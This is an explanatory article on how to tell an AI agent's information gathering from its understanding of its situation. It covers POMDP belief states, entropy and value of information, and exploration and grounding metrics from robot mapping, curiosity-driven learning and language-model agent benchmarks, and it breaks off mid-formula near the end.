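# Distinguishing an AI agent gathering information from actually understanding its situation

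## What it means for an agent to understand its situation

An AI agent is a program that acts on an environment, observes the result, and then picks its next action. The environment may be a building that a robot drives through, a folder of files, a website or a simulated warehouse. An observation may be a camera image, a sensor reading, the contents of a file or the output of a tool. Many agents now run on large language models, programs that read and produce text. These agents act by writing text, such as a search query or a command, which other software carries out.

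How much an agent has looked at is a poor guide to how well it will choose. An agent may open every file in a project and then make the one change that a note in those files rules out. Another may fail because it searched only two of ten rooms. These failures need different fixes. Telling them apart requires defining information and its value, then tracing an observation from when the agent receives it to when the agent makes its decision. Researchers in decision theory and operations research worked out most of these definitions decades before language-model agents existed.

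### Acting without seeing everything

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in a large office building. It sometimes overshoots when it moves, and a corridor sometimes looks to it like a corner. After a while it may be almost certain that it stands in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some small chance of the fifth. What should it do next? They treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process, usually shortened to POMDP, which has six parts:

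- S, the states the world might be in
- A, the actions open to the agent
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s
- Ω, the observations the agent might receive
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′

"Partially observable" means that the agent receives observations that depend on the state, but never the state itself. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

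The full sequence of observations and actions so far is the agent's history. A robot that reacted only to its latest observation would do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike, so it needs some use of its history. The POMDP gives that memory an exact form, the belief state b: a probability for each state the world might be in. After action a and observation o, the new belief in state s′ is

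b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, based on the old belief. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which this observation was likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

A small example from the same paper illustrates the formula. Four squares lie in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The robot is equally likely to start on any of those three. Each move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, but the robot stays put if a move would take it off the row. The robot moves east and does not see the goal. It now assigns a probability of 0.10 to the first square, 0.45 to the second and 0.45 to the fourth. It moves east again, still does not see the goal, and raises the probability of the fourth square to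 0.736. Although both observations were identical, the robot can work out where it probably is, because if it had started to the left of the goal, it would most likely have seen the goal within two moves east.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a properly computed belief state is a sufficient statistic for the agent's history, so more information about past actions and observations would not improve the agent's estimate of its present state or increase its expected reward. They therefore divide the agent into a state estimator, which updates the belief, and a policy, which uses the belief to choose an action.

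### Having the history and having the belief

Language-model agents mostly have no separate state estimator. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) also writes their loop as a POMDP, but the agent adds each new observation to the end of the interaction history, and the model picks its next action from the whole history. The model reads that history through its context window, the text it can take in at one time, measured in tokens (pieces of words). When the history outgrows the window, some of it must be left out. According to *PABU* (2026), designers pass along the raw history because, outside textbook cases, nobody knows how the environment behaves or what the ideal mapping from history to belief would be. But the growing prompt brings in irrelevant material and often leads to redundant actions, so *PABU* trains the model to write a compact belief in text as it goes.

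*Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues that a model with its whole history in the context window may still lack something a belief would give it. Suppose a robot finds room 1 empty and then room 2, or finds the same two rooms empty in the other order. If nothing else differs, the belief is the same, and an optimal policy never needs to treat the two cases differently. A language model, however, receives two different texts and will generally assign different probabilities to its next actions. Both sets of probabilities may be good, so the difference doesn't show that the model does badly on any given task. But it is a reason not to assume that a model with a full context window has computed a belief, since all the facts may be in the text without the model having put them together.

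### Bits and points

The usual unit of information comes from telephone and telegraph engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured uncertainty by entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where the p's are the probabilities of the possible outcomes. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely, so a fair coin has 1 bit and eight fair coins have 8. Shannon put meaning aside on purpose, as irrelevant to the engineering problem. What mattered to him was that a message is one out of a set of possible messages, and the number of bits is the same whether or not anybody needed to know which one.

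Information gain is the fall in entropy that an observation brings. In the form given by *Bayesian Active Learning for Censored Regression* (2024), it is the entropy of the belief beforehand minus the entropy of the belief afterwards:

IG(o) = H(b) − H(b′)

Before it looks, an agent can average this information gain over the observations it might receive, weighting each by its probability. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) credits the statistician Dennis Lindley with proposing this average in 1956 as a way to rate experiments. The average is never negative, although a single observation can leave the agent less certain than before. It is zero exactly when the observation is independent of the thing in question. Information gain is therefore always about something, and a count of bits can badly mislead if it leaves out what they are about.

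Ronald Howard asked a different question in 1966: what should a construction company pay to learn the lowest rival bid before it enters its own? His answer was the value of information, the expected result of the best decision with the observation minus the expected result of the best decision without it:

VOI = Σₒ Pr(o) · maxₐ EU(a | o) − maxₐ EU(a)

EU is expected utility, where utility may be money, points or any other measure of how good an outcome is. The left-hand term is the EU when the agent observes first and then picks the best action for what it has seen, and the right-hand term is the EU when it picks one action without observing. *ECE 307*, a University of Illinois course on engineering decisions, teaches two consequences of this: information is worth nothing if the agent would make the same decision whatever it learned, and no observation can be worth more than perfect information.

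An agent's expected gain in information, measured in bits, equals its expected gain in utility in one special case, which doesn't cover most agents. *A model-based adaptive sampling framework for infectious disease surveillance* (2026) describes how José Bernardo connected the two in 1979. In this case, the agent's whole task is to report a probability distribution, and the scoring rewards honest reports and depends only on the probability the agent gave to what turned out to be true. Under mild conditions, the score then has to be logarithmic, and Lindley's expected gain in bits is the expected gain in utility.

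### Two lockers

Suppose a robot must open one of two lockers, one of which holds a key. It has only one try, and it gets 10 points if it finds the key and 0 if it doesn't. The key is equally likely to be in either locker, so opening one right away is worth 5 points on average.

Somebody tossed a coin to decide whether to paint each of the corridor wall's eight panels red or blue. The robot records all eight colours, resolving 8 bits of uncertainty about the wall. But any given pattern has the same probability, 1 in 256, whether the key is in locker A or locker B, so this factor cancels in the belief formula and the robot's belief stays at one half for each locker. The robot has learned nothing about the key, so it scores 0 points for the 8 bits.

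There is also a label, and it names the locker with the key. Reading it takes the belief to certainty. That is 1 bit, and it raises the expected score from 5 to 10, so it is worth 5 points. (If reading the label cost 6 points' worth of time, the robot should of course leave it alone.)

Now suppose the robot reads the label and logs it correctly, but always opens locker A, whatever the label shows. It averages 5 points, so it has the bit but gains none of the 5 extra points that using it could bring.

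| What the robot does | Bits about the wall | Bits about the key | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a locker at once | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Records the eight colours, then opens a locker | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Reads the label and opens the locker it names | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Reads the label and always opens A | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The value-of-information formula does not apply to the last robot, because the maximum inside the sum is correct only for an agent that picks the best action for each observation. If "open A" replaces that maximum, the left-hand term drops to 5, the same as the right-hand term.

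*The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) sets out the general result behind this. Free evidence never lowers the expected quality of a decision, and it raises it whenever the agent thinks the evidence might reveal its original choice to be a mistake. Philosophers usually cite I. J. Good's 1967 paper for the theorem, but Janina Hosiasson had proved it by 1931. The theorem assumes that the agent updates its probabilities correctly and then chooses the option with the highest expected utility. It also assumes that the evidence is true and that, in each possible situation, exactly one of the things the agent might learn holds. Real agents may break these assumptions.

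Pettigrew gives an example of what happens without that last condition. There are four equally likely worlds, which can be pictured as numbered 1 to 4 around a circle. The agent learns only that it is in one of three of them, the actual world or one of its two neighbours, but not which of the three is actual. If the actual world is odd, the other two candidates are even, and vice versa. An agent that treats the three as equally likely and bets on odd or even accordingly will lose every time, although everything it learned was true.

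The word "free" matters too. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) notes that in the usual tests of information gathering, looking may take time, money or effort but never takes away an option. Outside those tests, looking can change what the agent can do next.

The theorem concerns averages, so a bad result alone does not show an observer that the agent misused the information it gathered. In another of Pettigrew's examples, staying indoors is worth 8 in any weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, all equally likely. Someone who knows only this should stay in, since going out averages 7. If they learn that it is not raining, they should go out, for an average of 10. If it turns out to be windy, they get 6 instead of 8. Asking about the rain was still right, because it raises the expected result from 8 to about 9.3.

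An unchanged decision also doesn't prove that the agent ignored the observation. Suppose locker A holds the key with probability 0.9, and the label is replaced with a scanner that is right 80% of the time. The robot's belief in A rises to about 0.97 if the scanner points to A and falls to about 0.69 if it points to B, so A is the better choice either way. The scanner provides about 0.1 bit of information about the key's location on average, but its value is zero because neither reading changes the best choice. A reading of B even raises the robot's uncertainty, from 0.47 bits to 0.89. A robot that opens A after either reading has reasoned well. To show that an agent neglects what it sees, a test needs an observation that should change the decision.

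### Gathering, integration and use

An average of 5 in the original version can arise in three ways, each corresponding to a stage at which an observation can be lost.

*Gathering* is obtaining the observation. A robot that never goes near the label fails at this. *Integration* is combining observations into a correct belief. Suppose the label reads "the locker facing the window", and the robot passed the window earlier. If it has both facts in its log but never connects them, it has gathered everything it needs and still does not know where the key is. *Use* is letting the belief change the decision. The robot that always opens A fails at this.

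The score does not distinguish these cases, and neither does a single success, since the robot that always opens A finds the key half the time. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) describe the same problem in long business simulations, where the final cost does not show whether an agent misread the hidden state of the world or read it correctly and failed to act. The second failure is known as the knowing-doing gap.

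Telling whether an agent understands its situation requires evidence other than its score. An evaluator can check the log for the label, then ask the robot where the key is, then watch which locker it opens. Another test is to swap the label between runs and see whether the robot's choice changes with it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) criticizes benchmarks that record only whether the agent completed its task, because task completion alone doesn't distinguish an agent that adapts to what it observes from one that follows a fixed pattern.

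Integration corresponds to the state estimator in the 1998 design, and use corresponds to the policy. Gathering has no separate component. The policy decides where to look, just as it decides what to open. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the framework does not distinguish actions that gain information from actions that change the world, because nearly every action does some of both. The stages therefore run in a loop. A robot that wrongly believes it has already searched the east corridor will not go there, so poor integration can look like poor gathering. In a language-model agent, one network does all of this, so the boundaries are even harder to find.

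Researchers have traced agents' poor understanding of their situation to different causes. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) named insufficient exploration as the main bottleneck in what agents know about an environment, ahead of retrieval from memory. The proposed reason is that developers typically optimise agents to finish the given task in few steps. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* reached nearly the opposite view, finding that agents consistently discover useful things they were not expecting and then ignore them. Both can be right, since one concerns the environment as a whole and the other a particular discovery. But more exploration would do little for agents that ignore what they find, even if it helps those that know too little about their environment.

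### A working sense of understanding

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines understanding as an agent's ability to construct, revise and exploit an internal belief about the space around it. The definition was written for rooms and objects, but it carries over to other settings. An agent constructs the belief by bringing it close to the probabilities that its history supports, revises it by moving it towards the new facts after the environment changes, and exploits it by acting on it in a task.

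An agent understands its situation to the extent that it can state the relevant facts, infer what it did not directly see, choose accordingly, and revise its beliefs when the world changes. The robot at the lockers should be able to name the locker with the key, infer without opening the other locker that it has no key, open the right one, and update its belief if someone moves the key in front of it. A test can easily omit revision, because a label that was accurate at noon is still in the log at one o'clock. In a POMDP, the transition probabilities T account for such changes. If other people use the lockers, the robot's belief in the noon label should weaken as time passes, even before any new observation arrives.

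An agent can have some of these abilities without the others, so understanding in this sense comes in degrees. Human-factors researchers, who study pilots and other operators, use a similar scale that runs from perceiving things to comprehending them to projecting what will happen next. In AI safety, "situational awareness" often refers more narrowly to a model's knowledge that it is an AI or that someone is testing it.

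Some philosophers will object that none of this is real understanding. The best-known form of the objection is John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, in which a man who follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters could give fluent answers without understanding Chinese. A robot that names the right locker, opens it and updates when the key moves might likewise be following rules, with no conscious experience and no grasp of what a key is for.

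We can concede that tests of this kind leave open whether anything in the machine grasps meaning or has experience. They settle the narrower, functional question of whether what the agent observed affected its belief and its decision. That question has a definite answer on either view of machine minds, and it is the one that matters to someone who wants the agent to open the right locker.

A more practical version of the objection does apply to the tests. An agent might pass because it has memorised the layout or guesses from what such buildings are usually like, so its answers are correct but don't depend on what it observed. Testers can detect this by using unfamiliar layouts and swapped labels, without settling what understanding really is.

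## Measuring how much an agent has explored

Information gathering is the easiest of the three stages to measure because it leaves a record that an evaluator can check without asking the agent anything. A robot leaves a path and a map, and a language-model agent leaves a log of the files it opened and the commands it ran. Evaluators usually measure coverage, which is the share of an environment, or of a list of facts about it, that the agent has reached or seen.

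### Cells, frontiers and map entropy

A robot that maps a building usually keeps an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into small square cells and stores the probability that each one contains something solid. Each laser scan updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, just as observations update a belief state. *Action-Aware Pro-Active Safe Exploration for Mobile Robot Mapping* (İşleyen, van de Molengraft and Arslan, 2025) classifies a cell as free if its probability is at or below a lower threshold, occupied if it is at or above an upper threshold, and unknown if it lies in between.

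The percentage of area mapped is the number of cells the robot has marked as free or occupied, divided by the number it could have mapped. An evaluator running a simulation can count the cells that could have been mapped from the true floor plan. A robot in an unfamiliar building can't, so it looks for frontiers, the borders between mapped free space and unmapped space. Brian Yamauchi proposed in 1997 that the robot keep driving to the nearest frontier. It has finished exploring when it can't reach any more frontiers.

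A percentage treats a cell that barely passed the threshold like one that the robot has scanned a hundred times. Map entropy keeps the difference. It applies Shannon's formula to each cell, which is either occupied or not, and adds up the results:

H = −Σᵢ [pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + (1 − pᵢ) log₂(1 − pᵢ)]

where pᵢ is the probability that cell i is occupied. Take a grid of six cells, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8. Before the first scan every probability is 0.5, so each cell contributes 1 bit and the map has 6 bits of entropy. Two scans might then change it as follows.

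| Cells | p after scan 1 | Bits | p after scan 2 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cells of open floor | 0.10 | 0.47 each | 0.01 | 0.08 each |
| One cell of wall | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| One cell at the edge of the scan | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| One cell behind the wall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Whole map | | 3.76 | | 2.20 |

Coverage is four out of six cells, or 67%, after the first scan and doesn't change after the second, even though the second scan removes about 1.6 bits of uncertainty.

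Adding up the cells' entropies assumes that the cells are independent, so the sum overstates the uncertainty of a robot that knows walls tend to run straight. A more serious problem is that entropy measures a map's uncertainty, not its accuracy. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEN*, a system for flying robots, point out that most exploration methods assume the robot knows exactly where it is, and that the map becomes distorted when the robot's position estimate drifts. If that estimate is off by a metre, the robot will draw every wall a metre out of place, and the map's entropy can be as low as that of a correct one.

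### Choosing where to look next

Many mapping systems use expected information to steer the robot. For each frontier they estimate G, the amount of new map that the robot would gain by going there, and d, the distance it would have to drive. The robot then picks the frontier with the highest value of

λ log G − d

where λ sets how much driving a given gain is worth. With λ at zero, this is Yamauchi's nearest-frontier rule.

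Ericson, Pedro and Jensfelt (2025), in *Information Gain Is Not All You Need*, argue that information gain is the wrong criterion for a robot that has to map a whole building. The robot will collect the same total information in any order, so it can only reduce how far it drives. If it goes for the largest gains first, it leaves small unexplored corners behind and has to drive back for them at the end. Collecting the most informative views first does make sense if the battery will run out before the robot finishes.

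Their alternative, distance advantage, is the average distance from a frontier to all the places the robot could reach, minus the distance from the robot to the frontier. Suppose a storeroom is 5 metres from the robot and on average 40 metres from the rest of the building, while a corridor is 3 metres from the robot and on average 20 metres from the rest. The storeroom scores 35 and the corridor 17, so the robot explores the storeroom first. It will probably pass the corridor again later.

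Across ten starting points in a simulated office, the robot drove an average of 1,578 metres with distance advantage, 1,893 with the nearest-frontier rule and 2,330 when it maximised gain. The order was the same in a cave and in a maze. More accurate estimates of the gain made the gain-maximising paths longer, and a negative λ, which sends the robot towards *less* new information, beat the nearest-frontier rule. The simulated robot knew its position perfectly and, in the main comparison, also had correct predictions of the nearby map. In the office, the ranking held without those predictions. İşleyen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with simulated and physical robots. They found that the travel needed to reach a frontier matters more than how much information it holds, because the robot must eventually observe every informative frontier.

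All of these routes end in a complete map, so they would score the same on final coverage. Neither that score nor any of the three rules addresses what the mapped things are.

### Adding what the objects are

An occupancy grid records that something solid is on a shelf, but not whether it is a cereal box or a stapler. *SCOUT* (Mao, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot a floor map and has it identify the objects. The robot builds a scene graph, a network in which each node is an object and each link is a relation such as "on" or "next to". Each object has a probability for every label it might have, so the robot can compute the entropy of the object's identity in the same way as for a grid cell.

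The robot scores each possible viewpoint by

(w₁ · certainty gain + w₂ · coverage gain) / travel distance

where the two weights add up to one. Coverage gain is the share of the target area that the view would show for the first time. Certainty gain is the share of the remaining label entropy that the view should remove. To estimate it, the system works out how much of the camera image each object would fill, allowing for anything in front of it, and how new the angle is. The bonus for a new angle is zero if the camera repeats an earlier view, peaks by default at 45 degrees from the nearest one, and falls back to zero on the opposite side. The robot stops when it has covered 95% of the area and every object's entropy is below 0.7.

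Mao and colleagues compared SCOUT with a "lawnmower" robot that swept the area along fixed viewpoints and identified the objects afterwards. In a simulated scene with ten objects side by side on a shelf and a lamp nearby, SCOUT found and labelled everything correctly, while the lawnmower found 79%. When the researchers turned two objects sideways and hid three others behind mugs and cans, SCOUT found 94% and the lawnmower 74%. These are averages of three runs in two small scenes, so they are early evidence, but they fit the idea that sweeping past an object is not enough to identify it.

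SCOUT never met its stopping rule in the harder scene. When it reached the limit of 50 observations, it was still uncertain about a few difficult cases, such as a stapler behind a mug. In one run it also failed to recognise two views of the shelf as the same shelf, and entered it in the graph twice. Label entropy doesn't reflect that kind of mistake, because the robot can be sure that each entry is a shelf.

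### The noisy television

SCOUT looks for views that should make it more certain, which works only if looking can reduce its uncertainty. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards, ran into this problem much earlier. A robot in a maze may get no reward until it finds the exit, so researchers add a second reward for exploring. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed basing this second reward on the agent's prediction errors. The agent trains a model to predict its next observation, and the worse the prediction, the higher the reward. Unfamiliar places should then attract the agent until it has learned to predict them.

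Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this kind of reward alone in 54 environments, many of them video games, and the agents did surprisingly well at the games' own objectives. They also showed that the reward fails where the environment is random. The standard illustration is a television showing static, where no model can predict the next frame, so the error never shrinks and the agent stays in front of the screen. The coin-toss panels in the lockers example would have the same effect if somebody repainted them every second, because each look would bring 8 new bits that had nothing to do with the key.

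Descriptions of the trap usually separate epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce, from aleatoric uncertainty, which it can't. One attempt to avoid the trap counted only errors about things the agent can affect, assuming that these wouldn't include a television across the room. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts how researchers defeated this method by giving the agent a remote control. *CIG* (2026) still uses this test, with an agent that controls when the picture refreshes but not what appears.

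Another remedy, also from 1991, is to reward learning progress, meaning the fall in prediction error, instead of the error. Suppose an agent's prediction error for a new room falls from 4 to 1 as it learns, while its error for the television stays at 7. The reward for surprise is now 1 for the room and 7 for the television, whereas the reward for progress is 3 for the room and 0 for the television.

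Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a version of this with errors on a logarithmic scale. One network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this predicted error minus the first network's current error. They prove, for a simple model of noise, that the reward is zero when the agent has gained no information about how the environment works, and otherwise at least proportional to the information gained.

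*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows how much noise can harm an agent's learning. Its test world is a grid of 900 cells. Of these, 450 are predictable, and noisy cells show a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, an agent that moved at random had an average prediction error of 2.3 on the predictable cells. An agent using one of Schmidhuber's 1991 formulas had an error of 7.1 on those cells, about the lowest error possible on the noisy ones. An agent using a second formula from 1991 had an error of 2.9, still slightly worse than moving at random.

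Noise can also inflate coverage. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), one room of a four-room maze contained a number that changed at random at every step, and each combination of position and number counted as a separate state. An agent rewarded for novelty reached 91% of the states, against 36% for an agent that pursued a goal. It did so by spending two to four times as long in the noisy room, so its higher coverage mostly reflected the random numbers it saw there. Its success rate also fell slightly more than the other agent's when the noise appeared. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which states it includes.

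### A checklist for language-model agents

Language-model agents often work in places without a floor plan, so somebody has to decide what counts as the whole. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, use a checklist. For each text-based game they extract a set of M checkpoints from the game's internal state: places to visit, objects to find and actions that work. Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, or ECC, is the share that the agent reaches during its exploration τ:

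ECC(τ) = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ∈ τ]

The term in the sum is 1 if the agent reached checkpoint cᵢ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a bedroom has eight checkpoints: the bed, the desk and the drawer as places, a book and a mug as objects, and picking up the book, opening the drawer and closing it as actions. An agent that visits all three places and picks up the book, but never touches the drawer or the mug, has reached five of the eight, so its ECC is 62.5%.

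A program awards the points by matching text. A place counts once the agent has received its description, an object once it appears after the agent has interacted with or examined something, and an action once the agent has carried it out. This avoids having another language model as judge, but an agent that received a description and took no notice of it gets the point all the same. (Some other tests count separately how often agents discover a useful thing and how often they interact with it.)

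Ye and colleagues let several models explore three games for up to 100 steps with no task to complete. Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) reached 89.5% of the checkpoints on average, and GPT-4.1 reached 49.3%. The small model Qwen3-4B reached 28.5% before it was trained to complete tasks and 18.8% afterward. In one bedroom, a model trained only on tasks looked around once and declared itself done. Its summary of the room was mostly general knowledge about households, plus a remark that it needed to explore.

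To test whether the exploration was useful, they gave each explorer's summary to the same model, Qwen3-4B, which then attempted the tasks. Its success rate rose by 8.6 percentage points with the summaries from Claude Opus 4.5 and by 2.0 points with those from GPT-4.1. The summaries from the five weaker explorers, which had covered between 13% and 31%, all lowered its success rate. The two with the highest coverage among these five lowered it the most, by 1.7 and 2.2 points. A large model presumably also writes better summaries, so coverage may not be the only reason for the gains from the strongest explorers.

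They then trained small models to explore, with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model makes eight attempts at the same environment, and the training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely in future. Five out of six attempts had a task and earned a reward for completing it. The sixth had no task, and its reward was its ECC. At test time a model either started on the task at once or explored first, wrote a summary, and then did the task with the summary in its context window. The average success rates for Qwen3-4B were:

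| Training | Straight to the task | Explore first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Training on both and exploring first gives 5.6 points more than ordinary task training. Of these, 3.3 points appear even when the model goes straight to the task without a summary, so more than half of the benefit doesn't come from what it learned by exploring beforehand. A likely reason is that exploration training changed how the model behaves when something goes wrong. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%, and the rate of recovery from errors rose from zero to 20%. In one failed run, a model with task training alone found the mug it was supposed to chill, but kept entering the command to cool it in the fridge while standing somewhere else, and got the reply "Nothing happens"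 until its 100 steps ran out.

Exploring first did not always help. In one of the games, a model trained with five exploration attempts for every task attempt succeeded 79.5% of the time when it went straight to the task and 73.2% when it explored first. Explorations of only ten steps also produced summaries that lowered success. The method also needs a complete list of checkpoints, which the developers could extract from a game's internals but which nobody has for an ordinary office network.

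### Judging exploration from the moves alone

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for moves that no reasonable strategy would include. Their agents move around a grid and learn what a cell contains only by stepping on it. Some cells hold subtasks, and a subtask may require the agent to complete others first. The subtasks have random names such as "B4KD", so general knowledge doesn't help. Exploration here means entering new cells, and exploitation means going back to a subtask that the agent can now complete.

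Which of these the agent should be doing depends on what it has found so far:

- If it has found nothing that it can complete, it must explore.
- If it can complete the final goal, it must go there.
- If it can complete some other subtask and has no unvisited cells left to try, it must go back to that subtask.
- If it can complete some other subtask and also has unvisited cells to try, it may do either.

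A move is an error if it neither enters a useful cell nor brings the agent closer to one. This rule alone has a loophole. An agent in a corridor with unvisited cells at both ends could walk back and forth forever, since every step brings it closer to one end. Park and colleagues therefore add a "stale score":

S = c + e + n

S covers the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a subtask. Over those moves, c counts the loops the agent has closed, e counts its uses of each connection between cells after the first two, and n counts its visits to each cell after the first two. A move that raises S is an error when the agent has more than one useful destination. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the corridor, steps up, comes back, steps down and comes back again. This third visit to the middle raises n to 1, so the metric flags the move. Going down a side branch once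 and returning does not raise S.

Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates, while the exploitation error rate accounted for less than 1%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result follows from the design, because an agent can't finish without finding the subtasks, and one that walks in circles uses up its steps. The error rates also depend on the path an agent takes, so they are better suited to describing its behaviour than to ranking it against other agents.

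A further experiment is more informative about the cause. At every turn, a simple program gave the agent a summary of its own history: the cells it had visited, the reachable cells it hadn't, and the subtasks it could now complete. The agent could have worked all of this out from its earlier observations. Yet GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. The exploration error rate fell by more than four-fifths for both models.

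These agents were therefore bad at exploring largely because they had lost track of where they had been. Measured by their moves, they failed to gather information, but much of the problem was that they failed to integrate what they had already found. An evaluator who saw only the exploration errors might have told them to look around more, when they needed a better record of what they had already seen.

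### Files read and tools tried

For an agent that works with documents, the natural counterpart to floor area is the number of files it has read. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reading more leads to better work. A studying system gets time in an environment before anyone tells it what the tasks will be, and leaves behind notes, indexes or scripts. A separate agent, the solver, then uses these to attempt the tasks. The study compared four studying systems on six benchmarks. One, Corpus2Skill, follows a fixed procedure that summarises a whole collection of documents and sorts it into a hierarchy. Two others are agents that decide for themselves what to read and write down.

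On one benchmark with about 100,000 documents, the solver's average score rose from 0.197 without study to 0.471 with Corpus2Skill, the best result of the four. On another with 697 US Treasury bulletins, Corpus2Skill processed every file, but the solver scored 0.535, slightly below the 0.549 it scored without study. An agent that had read fewer of the bulletins raised the solver's score to 0.633. When Samuel and colleagues fitted lines of score against files read, the slope was positive on the first benchmark, negative on the second and nearly flat on two more.

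The results for tools were similar, with one exception. A set of legal tasks had a single special tool, which opened binary documents such as Word files and spreadsheets. The two self-directed agents found it, and the solver scored between 0.35 and 0.38 with their notes, compared with 0.22 to 0.31 for the systems that never used it.

Samuel and colleagues warn that these fits do not isolate the effect of reading one more file or trying one more tool. The systems that read more also differed in how they read and what they wrote, and the steeper slopes came largely from Corpus2Skill, an outlier because it reads everything. The agents that found the legal tool may have done well for reasons other than finding it. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to run the same system on the same files and randomly vary how many it may open.

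Their experiment with study budgets comes closer to this, since they set the budget themselves, at between $1 and $50. On two of the three benchmarks, larger budgets brought no steady improvement. On the third, a set of legal tasks, they did for the self-directed agents, one of which raised the solver's score from 0.271 to 0.348. But a larger budget doesn't guarantee more reading, and the agents may have been poor at planning how to spend it. Study could also do harm, as in one case where incomplete notes led the solver to general pricing documents instead of the two files with the figures it needed.

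DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark with only seven files, gives the most telling comparison. Every studying system read all seven, so Samuel and colleagues left the benchmark out of their fits. Even with full coverage, the solver's score ranged from 0.324 with Corpus2Skill to 0.529 with one of the self-directed agents, though the higher figure varied by about 0.1 between study runs. That agent's notes included a correction to the benchmark's documentation. One file lists the card schemes as MasterCard, Visa, Amex and Other, but those in the payment data are NexPay, GlobalCard, SwiftCharge and TransactPlus.

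An agent that never opened the payment data could not have found this discrepancy, so low coverage can rule out that an agent learned something from a file. High coverage shows only that it had the opportunity. Two agents that opened both files get the same count, even if one compared them and found that the documentation was wrong while the other later searches the payments for Visa and reports that there were none.

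## Testing whether a robot's answers rest on what it saw

An evaluator can find out whether a robot that has driven through a kitchen registered the kettle on the counter by asking it which room the kettle was in. This is the idea behind embodied question answering, in which a robot or simulated agent moves through a place and answers questions about it. Abhishek Das and colleagues introduced the task in 2018. Most versions take place in simulated buildings, where the evaluator can check what was in front of the robot at every step.

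The percentage of correct answers is an unreliable measure of whether a robot used what it saw, because it can get many answers right without looking. It can guess that a kettle is in the kitchen, since kettles usually are. A question about the pillows on the bedroom bed reveals that the bedroom has a bed, and a list of options may contain only one plausible choice. In 2018, researchers tested for this with "blindfold" baselines, models that received the question but no images, and found that such models could exploit regularities in the test. Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Answering Without Arriving* that the robot may never have seen the evidence, may have seen it and lost it, or may have answered from images that didn't settle the question.

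OpenEQA, a benchmark from 2024, removed one of these giveaways. People wrote its questions, and the robot answers in its own words instead of picking an option. The language model GPT-4 then compares the answer with a reference answer and gives it a mark from 1 to 5. In one setting the robot answers from a record of an earlier tour, and in the other it explores for itself. But the mark depends only on the text of the answer, so a lucky guess gets the same mark as an answer based on what the robot saw.

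### Marking the answer against the view

EXPRESS-Bench, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Beyond the Destination*, tries to tell the two apart. It has 2,044 questions set in scans of real buildings, along 777 recorded routes. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions and reference answers from the image at the end of each route, and people then filtered them, mainly to make sure that each question had a single right answer. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, gives every answer two marks. Correctness, σ, runs from 1 to 5. Grounding, δ, takes one of three values:

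- 1 if the robot's last image shows the thing in question and the answer describes it accurately
- 0.5 if the image shows it but the answer describes it wrongly
- 0 if the image doesn't show it

The score, Exploration-Answer Consistency, multiplies the two marks and averages the result over all N questions:

C = (1/N) Σᵢ (σᵢ · δᵢ / 5) × 100%

In one example, the robot is asked whether the artwork on the living-room wall is colourful. The reference answer is "very colourful" and the robot answers "colourful", so σ is 5. But the robot's last image doesn't show the artwork, so δ is 0 and the answer scores 5 × 0 = 0. OpenEQA's method gives the same answer full marks. In another example, the robot looks at a table and reports a lamp that isn't there. Here σ is 1 and δ is 0.5, so the answer scores 0.5, or 10%. The robot can therefore score higher for a wrong answer when it is looking in the right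 place than for a correct guess when it isn't.

A second version of the score takes the length of the trip into account:

E = (1/N) Σᵢ (σᵢ · δᵢ / 5) · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ) × 100%

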